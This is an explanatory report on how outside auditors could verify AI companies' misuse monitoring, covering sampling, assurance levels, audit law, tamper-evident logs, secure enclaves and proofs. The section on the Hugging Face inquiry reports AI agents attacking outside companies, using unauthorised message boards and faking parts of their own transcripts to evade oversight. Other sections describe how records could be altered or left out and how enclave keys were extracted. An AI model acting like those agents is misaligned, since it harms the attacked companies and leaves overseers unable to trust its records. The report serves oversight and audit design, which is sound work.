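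The other 99.9 million conversations contain the remaining 20 cases. A random sample of 10,000 of them will almost certainly contain none. But when a random sample of n conversations contains no misuse, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Here that is 3 in 10,000, or roughly 30,000 of the 99.9 million conversations. The auditor would have good evidence of about 80 missed cases near the threshold but could not rule out tens of thousands elsewhere, so a report that gave only the estimate of 80 would badly mislead its readers.

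Auditors looking for misuse that the classifier scored as safe need leads that don't come from the classifier, such as complaints from other people, a second classifier built by somebody else, or accounts that the police have linked to crimes. The accounts linked to crimes are especially useful because the share that the first classifier had flagged directly measures its recall, at least for misuse that comes to police attention.

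### Protecting the users whose chats auditors read

Almost all of the 20,000 unflagged conversations in the sample would be private exchanges by people who had done nothing wrong. To protect their privacy, the company can require reviewers to work on its premises, using computers that can't copy or send anything. It can also remove names and addresses and give each account a code number. The auditor can publish only totals, and merge any categories so small that a reader might recognise someone in them.

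Reviewers may find a real and urgent threat that the company missed, so they need a procedure, agreed in advance, for passing it on immediately. The auditor still counts the case as a miss.

Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having AI summarise it. Summaries would protect some of users' privacy, but the AI could leave out the one sentence that shows what a user intended. Auditors would have to compare some summaries with the original conversations.

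Auditors can answer some questions without anyone reading a conversation. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2023 pilot in which outside researchers analysed viewing data from the French video platform Dailymotion without seeing the data itself, using tools from OpenMined, an organisation that develops software for this purpose. An auditor could use the same approach to count the flags that went more than two days without a decision.

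In the summer of 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used OpenMined's software to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that both sides approved the code before it ran on encrypted hardware. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see their prompts or the model's responses.

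With a similar arrangement, an auditor could run its own classifier over a company's conversations without reading them or telling the company what the classifier looks for. People would still have to read some of the results to check that the classifier was right. The pilot also left AVERI partly dependent on Google. MINT Research reports that AVERI could not inspect all of the code, and Google's own services verified that the hardware was running what both sides had approved. Legal agreements and code review were a larger burden than the encryption, which added less than 5% to the computing work. AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence, so the public learned that the method works but not how the model scored.

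### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much they take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They define the levels for a company's safety and security as a whole, including its handling of deliberate misuse. The table's third column, which applies the levels to misuse monitoring, is not part of their definition.

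| Level | What the auditor relies on | What this could mean for misuse monitoring | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely the company's own information, mostly about one system | Written procedures, classifier tests and records that the company selects | Best current practice, and the recommended baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, fewer company statements, and a wider view of the organisation | Samples drawn by the auditor, reviewers' decisions and staff interviews | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
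| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, across all relevant systems and processes | Continuing access to logs and to other systems that can confirm them | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Proof that the company has not hidden, altered or invented records | Not yet feasible |

Auditors should get more access at higher levels. Depending on the scope of the audit, Brundage and colleagues would let auditors interview staff and examine the model's internal workings, its training, and the company's use of computing power and governance records. An audit limited to written protocols, like those OpenAI showed to the Canadian AI Safety Institute, would not go beyond the first level.

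Companies may refuse some requests at any level of access. Auditors can discourage unjustified refusals by agreeing in advance that these will count against the company's claim. If a company withholds legally privileged conversations but offers a redacted version, the auditor has no reason to think worse of its monitoring. But if it refuses to provide any unflagged conversations and gives no good reason, the auditor should report that its claim about recall is unsupported.

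Financial auditors can decline to give an opinion when managers withhold records, and American courts can presume that electronic records were unfavourable to a party that destroyed them on purpose. An auditor of misuse monitoring should be slower than a court to assume that withheld records are unfavourable, since a company may refuse access out of excessive caution. It is usually more accurate to call the company's claims "unsupported" than "false", but a company that advertises its safety would still want to avoid that verdict.

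### The terms of the Hugging Face inquiry

OpenAI accepted an outside inquiry after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The inquiry shows how the terms of access limit what investigators can find. It can't show how well OpenAI monitors ChatGPT users, because the attack was misbehaviour by AI agents during OpenAI's own test of hacking skills, not misuse by a customer.

Goyal and colleagues point out that three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. Two worked for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The researchers had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators describe the same terms in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*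 (2026).

The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its investigation and its plans for preventing another attack. OpenAI also set the period, June 26 to July 13, although agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and the compromise of OpenAI's systems continued after July 13. METR's report does not establish whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents sooner.

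As far as readers can tell, the redactions limited the report less than the scope did. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. But the investigators had secured the right to describe the terms of their work and to indicate whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They wrote that it had not, apart from redactions noted in the text.

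The choice of records had a much larger effect. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether these were enough, the investigators took 100 random messages from the agents' main message board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those to an agent in the supplied transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

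OpenAI then provided about 1,200 transcripts from a broader search, some of which the investigators already had. The combined set covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board. From these records, the investigators learned that agents had faked parts of their own transcripts, with clear evidence in at least 96. They would have missed this if they had stopped after the two days originally planned. That could have happened without OpenAI hiding anything, because its first search found the kind of activity it already knew to look for. An auditor of misuse monitoring would face the same problem if the company supplied only conversations that its software had flagged.

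The investigators also depended on OpenAI in other ways. They took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, and copies of that model had made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. They could not rule out that the model had misled them. They also acknowledged that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions.

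In October 2026, METR reported that researchers with deep access to OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents had found gaps in it. A company can also learn a lot by reviewing its own records. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic reviewed its records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and discovered that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone noticing.

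### How much access an auditor needs

Goyal and colleagues tested how auditors' results depend on model access, data and computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. The lowest level of access gave a probe only the model's output. Higher levels added numerical scores, then the model's internal layers. The researchers measured data by the number of queries or transcripts, and computing power by the size of the probe.

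In the first experiment, the probes estimated the fairness gap of each of 1,650 small classifiers, meaning the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and with reasonably large probes, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the outputs already contain the averages the auditor wants to compare.

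The second experiment used 1,500 small classifiers to test whether a probe could detect a dishonest developer that replaced the model's real response to a query with its response to a different one. The researchers measured how often a probe would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Probes given only the final prediction scored about 0.5, however much data and computing power they had. Access to the model's scores and internal layers raised their average result by about 0.19.

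In the third experiment, the probes were tested on recognising lies told by four large language models. Access to one internal layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with that one layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 of a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. With the layer and 3,000 transcripts, the score was 0.98. But the probes were much worse at recognising kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

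None of the experiments tested access to logs, which Goyal and colleagues mention only as a possible extension, so a regulator can't use their results to decide how many conversations an auditor of misuse monitoring should read. The results do suggest that the number depends on what the auditor is checking. An auditor measuring how long flags wait for review probably needs many records but little technical access. More of the same records may not help at all in checking whether the company has supplied genuine ones. The drop from 0.99 to 0.67 is also a reason to be cautious about seeded tests, since it shows that a detector with near-perfect results on familiar cases can do badly on unfamiliar ones.

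### What the companies accept and what they resist

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, set out its members' approach to outside assessments in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The Forum supports them "where appropriate". Assessors may confirm a company's own tests, apply different methods or supply expertise that the company lacks. The Forum describes these assessments as complementing internal safety processes, not replacing them, and wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary.

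This falls well short of a commitment to open the logs, and the Forum's report explicitly excludes broader AI auditing and checks of legal compliance. But the report also contains a good argument for log access. In discussing reviews of safety documents, the Forum concedes that documents describe "intended designs rather than operational implementations" and reveal little about performance under stress. An auditor would find out from the logs how the monitoring performed.

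Giving auditors only the minimum information is a reasonable rule if the claim being checked determines the minimum. An auditor checking how quickly a company reviews flags needs time stamps but no conversations. One checking what share of misuse the software catches needs unflagged conversations, however sensitive they are. If the company alone decides what is necessary, it can make its claim impossible to test. The secrecy objection applies more strongly to publishing thresholds and transcripts than to showing them to a few people under supervision.

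The Forum also points to the cost of thorough assessments and the shortage of qualified assessors. The reading need not be very expensive. If two people each read 20,000 conversations and spend five minutes on each one, the work takes about 3,300 hours, less than two people's work for a year. Lawyers, engineers and secure equipment would add to the cost, but a company with billions in revenue could afford it. A small developer might not be able to, and could reasonably have a smaller audit.

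Finding qualified auditors may be harder. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) notes that external evaluators often have few resources and limited insight into how companies develop their models. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that private companies largely control the data and computing power that auditors need, and that enforcement will be weak if the only qualified experts work for the companies under scrutiny.

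Even a qualified auditor has a reason to be lenient if the company it audits hires it and can replace it next year. AVERI takes no cash from the leading AI companies or their executives, though it accepts computing credits from several of them. Its director, Miles Brundage, has suggested pooled industry funding or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between AI companies and auditors. Such moves are common because the field is still small, and Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI.

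### Illinois's audit requirement

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law, SB 315, covers developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 1, 2028, each must hire an independent third party to audit it every year. The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of such models, and must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements.

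Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years. Failing to commission an audit can cost up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Lawyers describe the scope of the audit differently. Levi and colleagues write that it covers the developer's internal controls and its obligations under the Act. DLA Piper (2026) quotes narrower wording, under which the auditor checks compliance with the section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines such risks about as narrowly as California's does.

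On either reading, the audit could leave out most misuse monitoring. If a developer's framework lists monitoring as a protection against biological weapons, the auditor could reasonably ask whether that monitoring operates as described. But the framework need not mention fraud, stalking or a planned school shooting. A developer can also make compliance easy by promising little. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that companies' frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. An auditor could truthfully confirm that a company monitors for dangerous requests, as it promised in its framework, without estimating how many it misses.

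Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice must have independent experts assess their models for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: a company may skip this if the model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed, or if the company can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The code requires companies to give evaluators adequate access to the model, including its internal activations and reasoning. Evaluators can use that access to learn what the model can do, but not whether anyone noticed a customer misusing it.

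The first Illinois audits will be more informative about monitoring if the auditors do more than check documents. When the redacted reports appear, readers should look for how many real conversations the auditor examined, who selected them, and whether the sample included any that the company's software had not flagged.

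## Checking that logs are complete and unaltered

An auditor who picks conversations at random from a company's numbered list still has to trust the list. The company could have removed a conversation, never recorded it, or changed a reviewer's decision about it. Goyal and colleagues cite research showing that an audited party can manipulate the evidence, so auditors also need to test the evidence.

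Reading a log carefully is a poor way to tell whether it has been altered. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one change to each of 115 records of work by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Three people read each copy, and the majority identified only 37% of the altered copies and wrongly called 10% of the originals altered. The best of three AI models identified 49% of the altered copies and was wrong about 5% of the originals.

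Cryptography can expose changes far more reliably if the company commits to the log's contents before it has a reason to change them. Finding events that the company never recorded requires a separate source.

### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log uses hashes to let outsiders detect later changes or deletions. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a record. The same record always produces the same hash, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to write a second record with the same hash.

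To protect a log of any length, the company takes four steps:

1. Calculate a hash for every record.
2. Join the hashes in pairs and calculate a new hash for each pair.
3. Repeat this with the new hashes until only one remains, the root.
4. Lodge the root with an outside party, such as a regulator, which notes the date.

Suppose a log contains four review decisions, and the company lodges the root on September 30. In October, a user attacks someone. A reviewer had earlier dismissed a flag on that user, and an employee now changes record 3 from "flagged, dismissed" to "not flagged". The hashes in the table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

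| Hash of | On September 30 | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Record 1 | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| Record 2 | 9c07 | 9c07 |
| Record 3 | b25e | 61d8 |
| Record 4 | 0e94 | 0e94 |
| Records 1 and 2 together | 77c3 | 77c3 |
| Records 3 and 4 together | d41a | 2b6f |
| Root | 58e0 | c913 |

In November, an auditor calculates the root from the log and gets c913 instead of 58e0, which proves that somebody has changed the log since September 30. Deleting a record or swapping two would also change the root. The root alone doesn't identify the altered record, but an auditor who had also kept the two hashes below it could narrow the search to records 3 and 4.

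The root doesn't protect against changes made before the company lodged it. A company that lodges one root per quarter has up to three months to alter its log, so it should lodge one at least daily. The expense is negligible because a root is only 32 bytes with a common type of hash.

The company can also prove that one record is in the log without handing over the rest. For record 3, it gives the auditor the record, the hash of record 4, and the joint hash of records 1 and 2. The auditor calculates the hash of record 3, combines it with the other two in turn, and checks that the result is 58e0. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a million records contains about 20 hashes (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), or 640 bytes. The company could attach a proof like this to every conversation that an auditor samples.

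Logs keep growing, so auditors also need to know that the new log still contains the old one. If the log in the example grows to seven records, the company can prove with one more hash that the first four are unchanged.

A hash doesn't reveal a long conversation, but anyone can guess a short record such as "dismissed", hash the guess and compare the two hashes. The company can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it. It can also delete a conversation on the usual schedule and keep only the hash and the random number. Nobody can recover the text from these, but if the police later find an exact copy on a suspect's phone, the company can supply the random number. An auditor can then confirm that the copy matches the hash.

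### Public logs of web certificates

Websites already rely on logs of this kind. A certificate shows a browser that it has reached, say, a bank's real site, so a certificate issued to the wrong person could help an impostor. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public logs where the owner of a web address can look for certificates they did not request. *Right to History* (2026) reports that such logs protect billions of certificates, and cites a test in which a proof for a log of 80 million events took up only 3 kilobytes.

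When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. Anyone who has seen the receipt can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the log cannot provide that proof, its operator has broken the commitment to include the certificate. Browsers can refuse certificates that come without a receipt, so issuers have a strong reason to log every certificate.

This system would be hard to apply to misuse logs for two reasons. Certificates are public, so their owners can search for mistakes, but an AI company can publish only the roots, not the conversations. Also, a chatbot will answer a question whether or not the company logs the exchange, so users have no reason to insist on a receipt.

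Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest operator of one of the web's logs can show different versions of it to different people. An AI company could do the same by giving one root to its auditor and another to a regulator, unless the two compare them or the company has to publish every root. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, would have other parties check and cosign each issuer's log.

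### Why an intact log can still be incomplete

Hashes protect whatever the company put into the log, including any falsehoods. Dai and colleagues tested this on a program that runs a coding agent and records its work. They added a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the previous one, then made the program omit the AI model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the records were already false when the program hashed them.

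Records can be incomplete without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used program of the same type, accepts only one tool request at a time. When a model sent several in one message, the program rejected the message and recorded neither the message nor the rejection. For this or one other reason, the records of 19 of 28 runs were missing requests the model had made, yet nothing in those records looked wrong.

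Developers of logging tools sometimes acknowledge this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for AI agents, lists completeness as an "explicit non-goal". The recorder protects the events that reach it but doesn't guarantee that every event does.

Dai and colleagues found the missing material by keeping a second record, outside the program's control, of its messages to and from the model and its actions on the computer. They wrote the rules for comparing the two records before the final test. Entries found only in the outside record pointed to omissions, and entries found only in the program's own record pointed to made-up entries. This method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

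### What makes a claim about logs auditable

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. For a claim that every action followed a policy, the verdict can be "contradicted", "supported" or "undecidable".

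One of the claims Zhao examines is "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof". To test it, an auditor checks the log's signatures and hashes against keys and an earlier root held by another party, then compares the log with a record that the agent does not write. Even if both checks succeed, the auditor cannot show that the log is tamper-proof, because the method detects tampering but doesn't prevent it. The auditor also cannot rule out events missing from both records.

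An example Zhao invented for teaching shows how the checks can disagree. A company's agent sends documents by email and keeps a signed log. The log passes verification and lists three emails, but the company's mail server shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the account, so the verdict on that email is "undecidable" until another record identifies the sender. Zhao has not tested the method on real agents.

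A signed log can never prove its own completeness. Two companies could have identical logs, signatures and roots even if one recorded everything and the other left out a conversation in which its chatbot helped an attacker. An auditor who sees only the logs must reach the same verdict on both, and "supported" would be wrong for the second company. Better cryptography doesn't help, because the two sets of evidence are the same.

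Disproving a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. If a company says it logs every conversation, one authenticated conversation missing from its log refutes the claim. To support the claim, the auditor needs outside records that would have revealed any missing conversation.

### Applying this to misuse logs

Zhao writes about what agents do, such as sending emails, while misuse logs record what users ask for and how the company responds. The four requirements and the need for a second record still apply with little change. But Zhao counts a mail server run by another team in the same company as independent. An audit of misuse monitoring examines the whole company, so the second record has to come from outside it.

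Zhao also assumes that the audited party may leave out actions but never invents them. An AI company that wants to look diligent could invent reviews or referrals, so the auditor should compare the records in both directions, as Dai and colleagues did. How fully the auditor can do this depends on the event.

| Event in the log | Record outside the company's control | What could still be missing |
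|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Copies kept by users, testers or business customers | Conversations of attackers who never hand over a copy |
| Automatic flag | Usually none | Flags deleted before the company lodges the root |
| Review decision | Usually none | Decisions that the company rewrites early or never records |
| Ban | The notice sent to the user | Bans of users who never come forward |
| Referral | The police file, or NCMEC's for child abuse material | Cases that reviewers considered referring but didn't |

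The two rows without an outside record cover the stages that matter most for judging monitoring. The company can make deletions harder to hide by recording a classifier result for every conversation, flagged or not, so that a missing result is obvious. It could still change a result before lodging the root, which is another reason to lodge roots often.

Receipts would strengthen the first row. As soon as a conversation ends, the company would send the user a signed receipt containing the hash of the conversation and the time. An auditor could later collect receipts from volunteers and testers and ask the company to prove that each conversation is in its log. If the company had dropped 1% of conversations at random, checking 300 randomly chosen receipts would reveal at least one omission about 95% of the time. If it had dropped only conversations that looked dangerous, receipts from ordinary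 users would reveal little, and the auditor would need receipts from covert tests.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) objects that a signed receipt is only a statement by the party suspected of cheating, which is a good objection if a company presents receipts as proof of its own honesty. Here the auditor uses receipts to look for contradictions, and a company would struggle to explain a signed receipt for a conversation missing from its log.

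AI companies could adapt existing software to check that logs are complete and unaltered. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a prototype that creates a durable receipt when an AI system records a policy decision. The prototype has no outside witness yet, so it can't stop a dishonest operator from showing different records to different people.

Anthropic says that a tamper-proof log records each time an approved reviewer opens a retained conversation. An auditor should again ask who outside Anthropic holds the log's roots, and which other record would show that a reviewer had bypassed the log. When Amazon's cloud division stores the conversations, its access records might show this.

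### Calculating a flag rate inside secure hardware

Suppose a company says that its software flagged 0.1% of conversations last quarter. An outsider can check the figure without reading any conversations if the calculation runs inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The check could work like this:

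1. The company and the auditor approve a short program that counts conversations and flags.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the hardware signs a hash of the software inside. Both sides check that it matches the program they approved.
3. The company sends its encrypted log into the enclave. The program calculates the log's root and stops if it differs from the one lodged earlier.
4. The program releases the two totals and the flag rate, with a signature, and nothing else.

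*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a similar procedure for testing AI models. The side that hosts the enclave has only one extra power, which is to switch it off. Auditors should therefore treat an unexplained shutdown as they would a refusal to supply records.

This method requires trusting the hardware's maker, which can be a mistake. SecurityWeek reported that researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology extracted secret keys from enclaves based on Intel and AMD technology by placing a device between a computer's processor and its memory. An attacker with such keys can run software outside the enclave while making it appear to run inside. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which an AI company has if the enclave is in its own data centre, so the auditor should insist on hardware that the company does not control.

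*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) suggests another protection, which is to repeat the calculation on different manufacturers' hardware. Readers could then decide which result to trust. But a flaw in any one of the enclaves could expose the conversations.

Counting flags takes little computing power, but the cost rises if the auditor reruns a classifier. Schnabl and colleagues ran safety tests on a small language model inside an enclave. Processing 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar machine without one, and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Most of the gap arose because their enclave could not use a graphics chip. Newer enclaves can, so the extra cost should now be much smaller.

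The human steps may take longer than the computing. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Agreeing on and running one calculation took 28 minutes, but moving data and computing took only 71 seconds of that. The pilot used an old public model and five rows of test data in place of confidential material.

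The 2026 trial with Google's Gemini model was the first to protect real secrets on both sides. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own unreleased prompts after AVERI had finished, according to OpenMined. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents the method mainly as a way to keep test questions from leaking to the model's developer. Neither trial involved users' conversations, so it is still unknown whether a company would accept the same arrangement for its misuse logs.

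### Proving the same figure with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data used in it or relying on a trusted chip. The company first commits to the data with a short fingerprint, like the root of a log. It then produces a proof that anyone can check against the fingerprint and the published result.

This method suits flag counts well because the number of flags is a sum, with each flagged conversation counting as 1 and every other conversation as 0. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the sumcheck protocol, a standard technique for proving such sums. The checker sends random challenges, and each of the company's answers halves the size of the remaining problem. About a million records take 20 rounds, and if the company lied about the total, the checker would almost certainly detect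 it in one of them.

Readers have to trust the mathematics and the software, but not a hardware maker or the company. The proof still covers only the records the company committed to. If the company left out a million conversations before committing, it could produce a valid proof of a misleading rate.

Proving that the declared classifier produced those flags takes much more computation, because the proof has to cover every step inside the classifier. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that one proof for a language model with seven billion parameters took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. With a classifier of that size and one proof per conversation, one machine would take about 108 hours for a sample of 1,000 conversations and more than 1,200 years for all 100 million in a quarter. *NanoZK* (2026) recommends its own proofs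 for later audits and sampled checks but not for live chat, because they take minutes.

Proof times are falling quickly. Xia and colleagues list one system that took about 0.39 seconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model, and a newer commercial one that takes 0.019 seconds per token for a 31-billion-parameter model. At the newer speed, 100 million conversations of 1,000 tokens each would take about 60 years on one chip, so around 240 chips could finish them within the quarter. This estimate is rough because the two systems used different hardware and security settings, and neither was proving a misuse classifier.

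Researchers have so far tested these proofs on openly available models, not on a company's misuse monitoring. An auditor would also need to check exactly what each proof establishes. For example, Song's system can prove that a provider used the model it advertised, but a separate safety classifier needs its own commitment. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the committed computation and still pass.

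### A correct flag rate and correct flags

Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs cannot show that the software flagged the right conversations. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) states that a signed statement from an enclave proves "code identity, not benignity". In the earlier example, a company could have the same flag rate whether its software caught 90% of misuse or 9%, and it could prove that rate in both cases.

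In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used an Amazon enclave to prove that a particular safety filter had checked an AI agent's responses. The enclave made the agent and its filters 25% to 38% slower and required a machine that cost 18.5 times as much per hour. The checks detected all 210 simulated attempts to change the filter, the signed statement or the response.

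The filter was much less reliable than the proof. On a standard set of conversations, it caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of the content it marked as unsafe was harmless. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise the proof as showing that their systems are safe.

People still have to judge a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations to find out whether the flags are right. The auditor can deposit a root for these judgements before seeing the company's decisions, so that neither side can change its answers afterwards. A program in an enclave could then compare the judgements with the company's decisions and publish the precision, along with an estimate of recall and its margin of error, without revealing the conversations.
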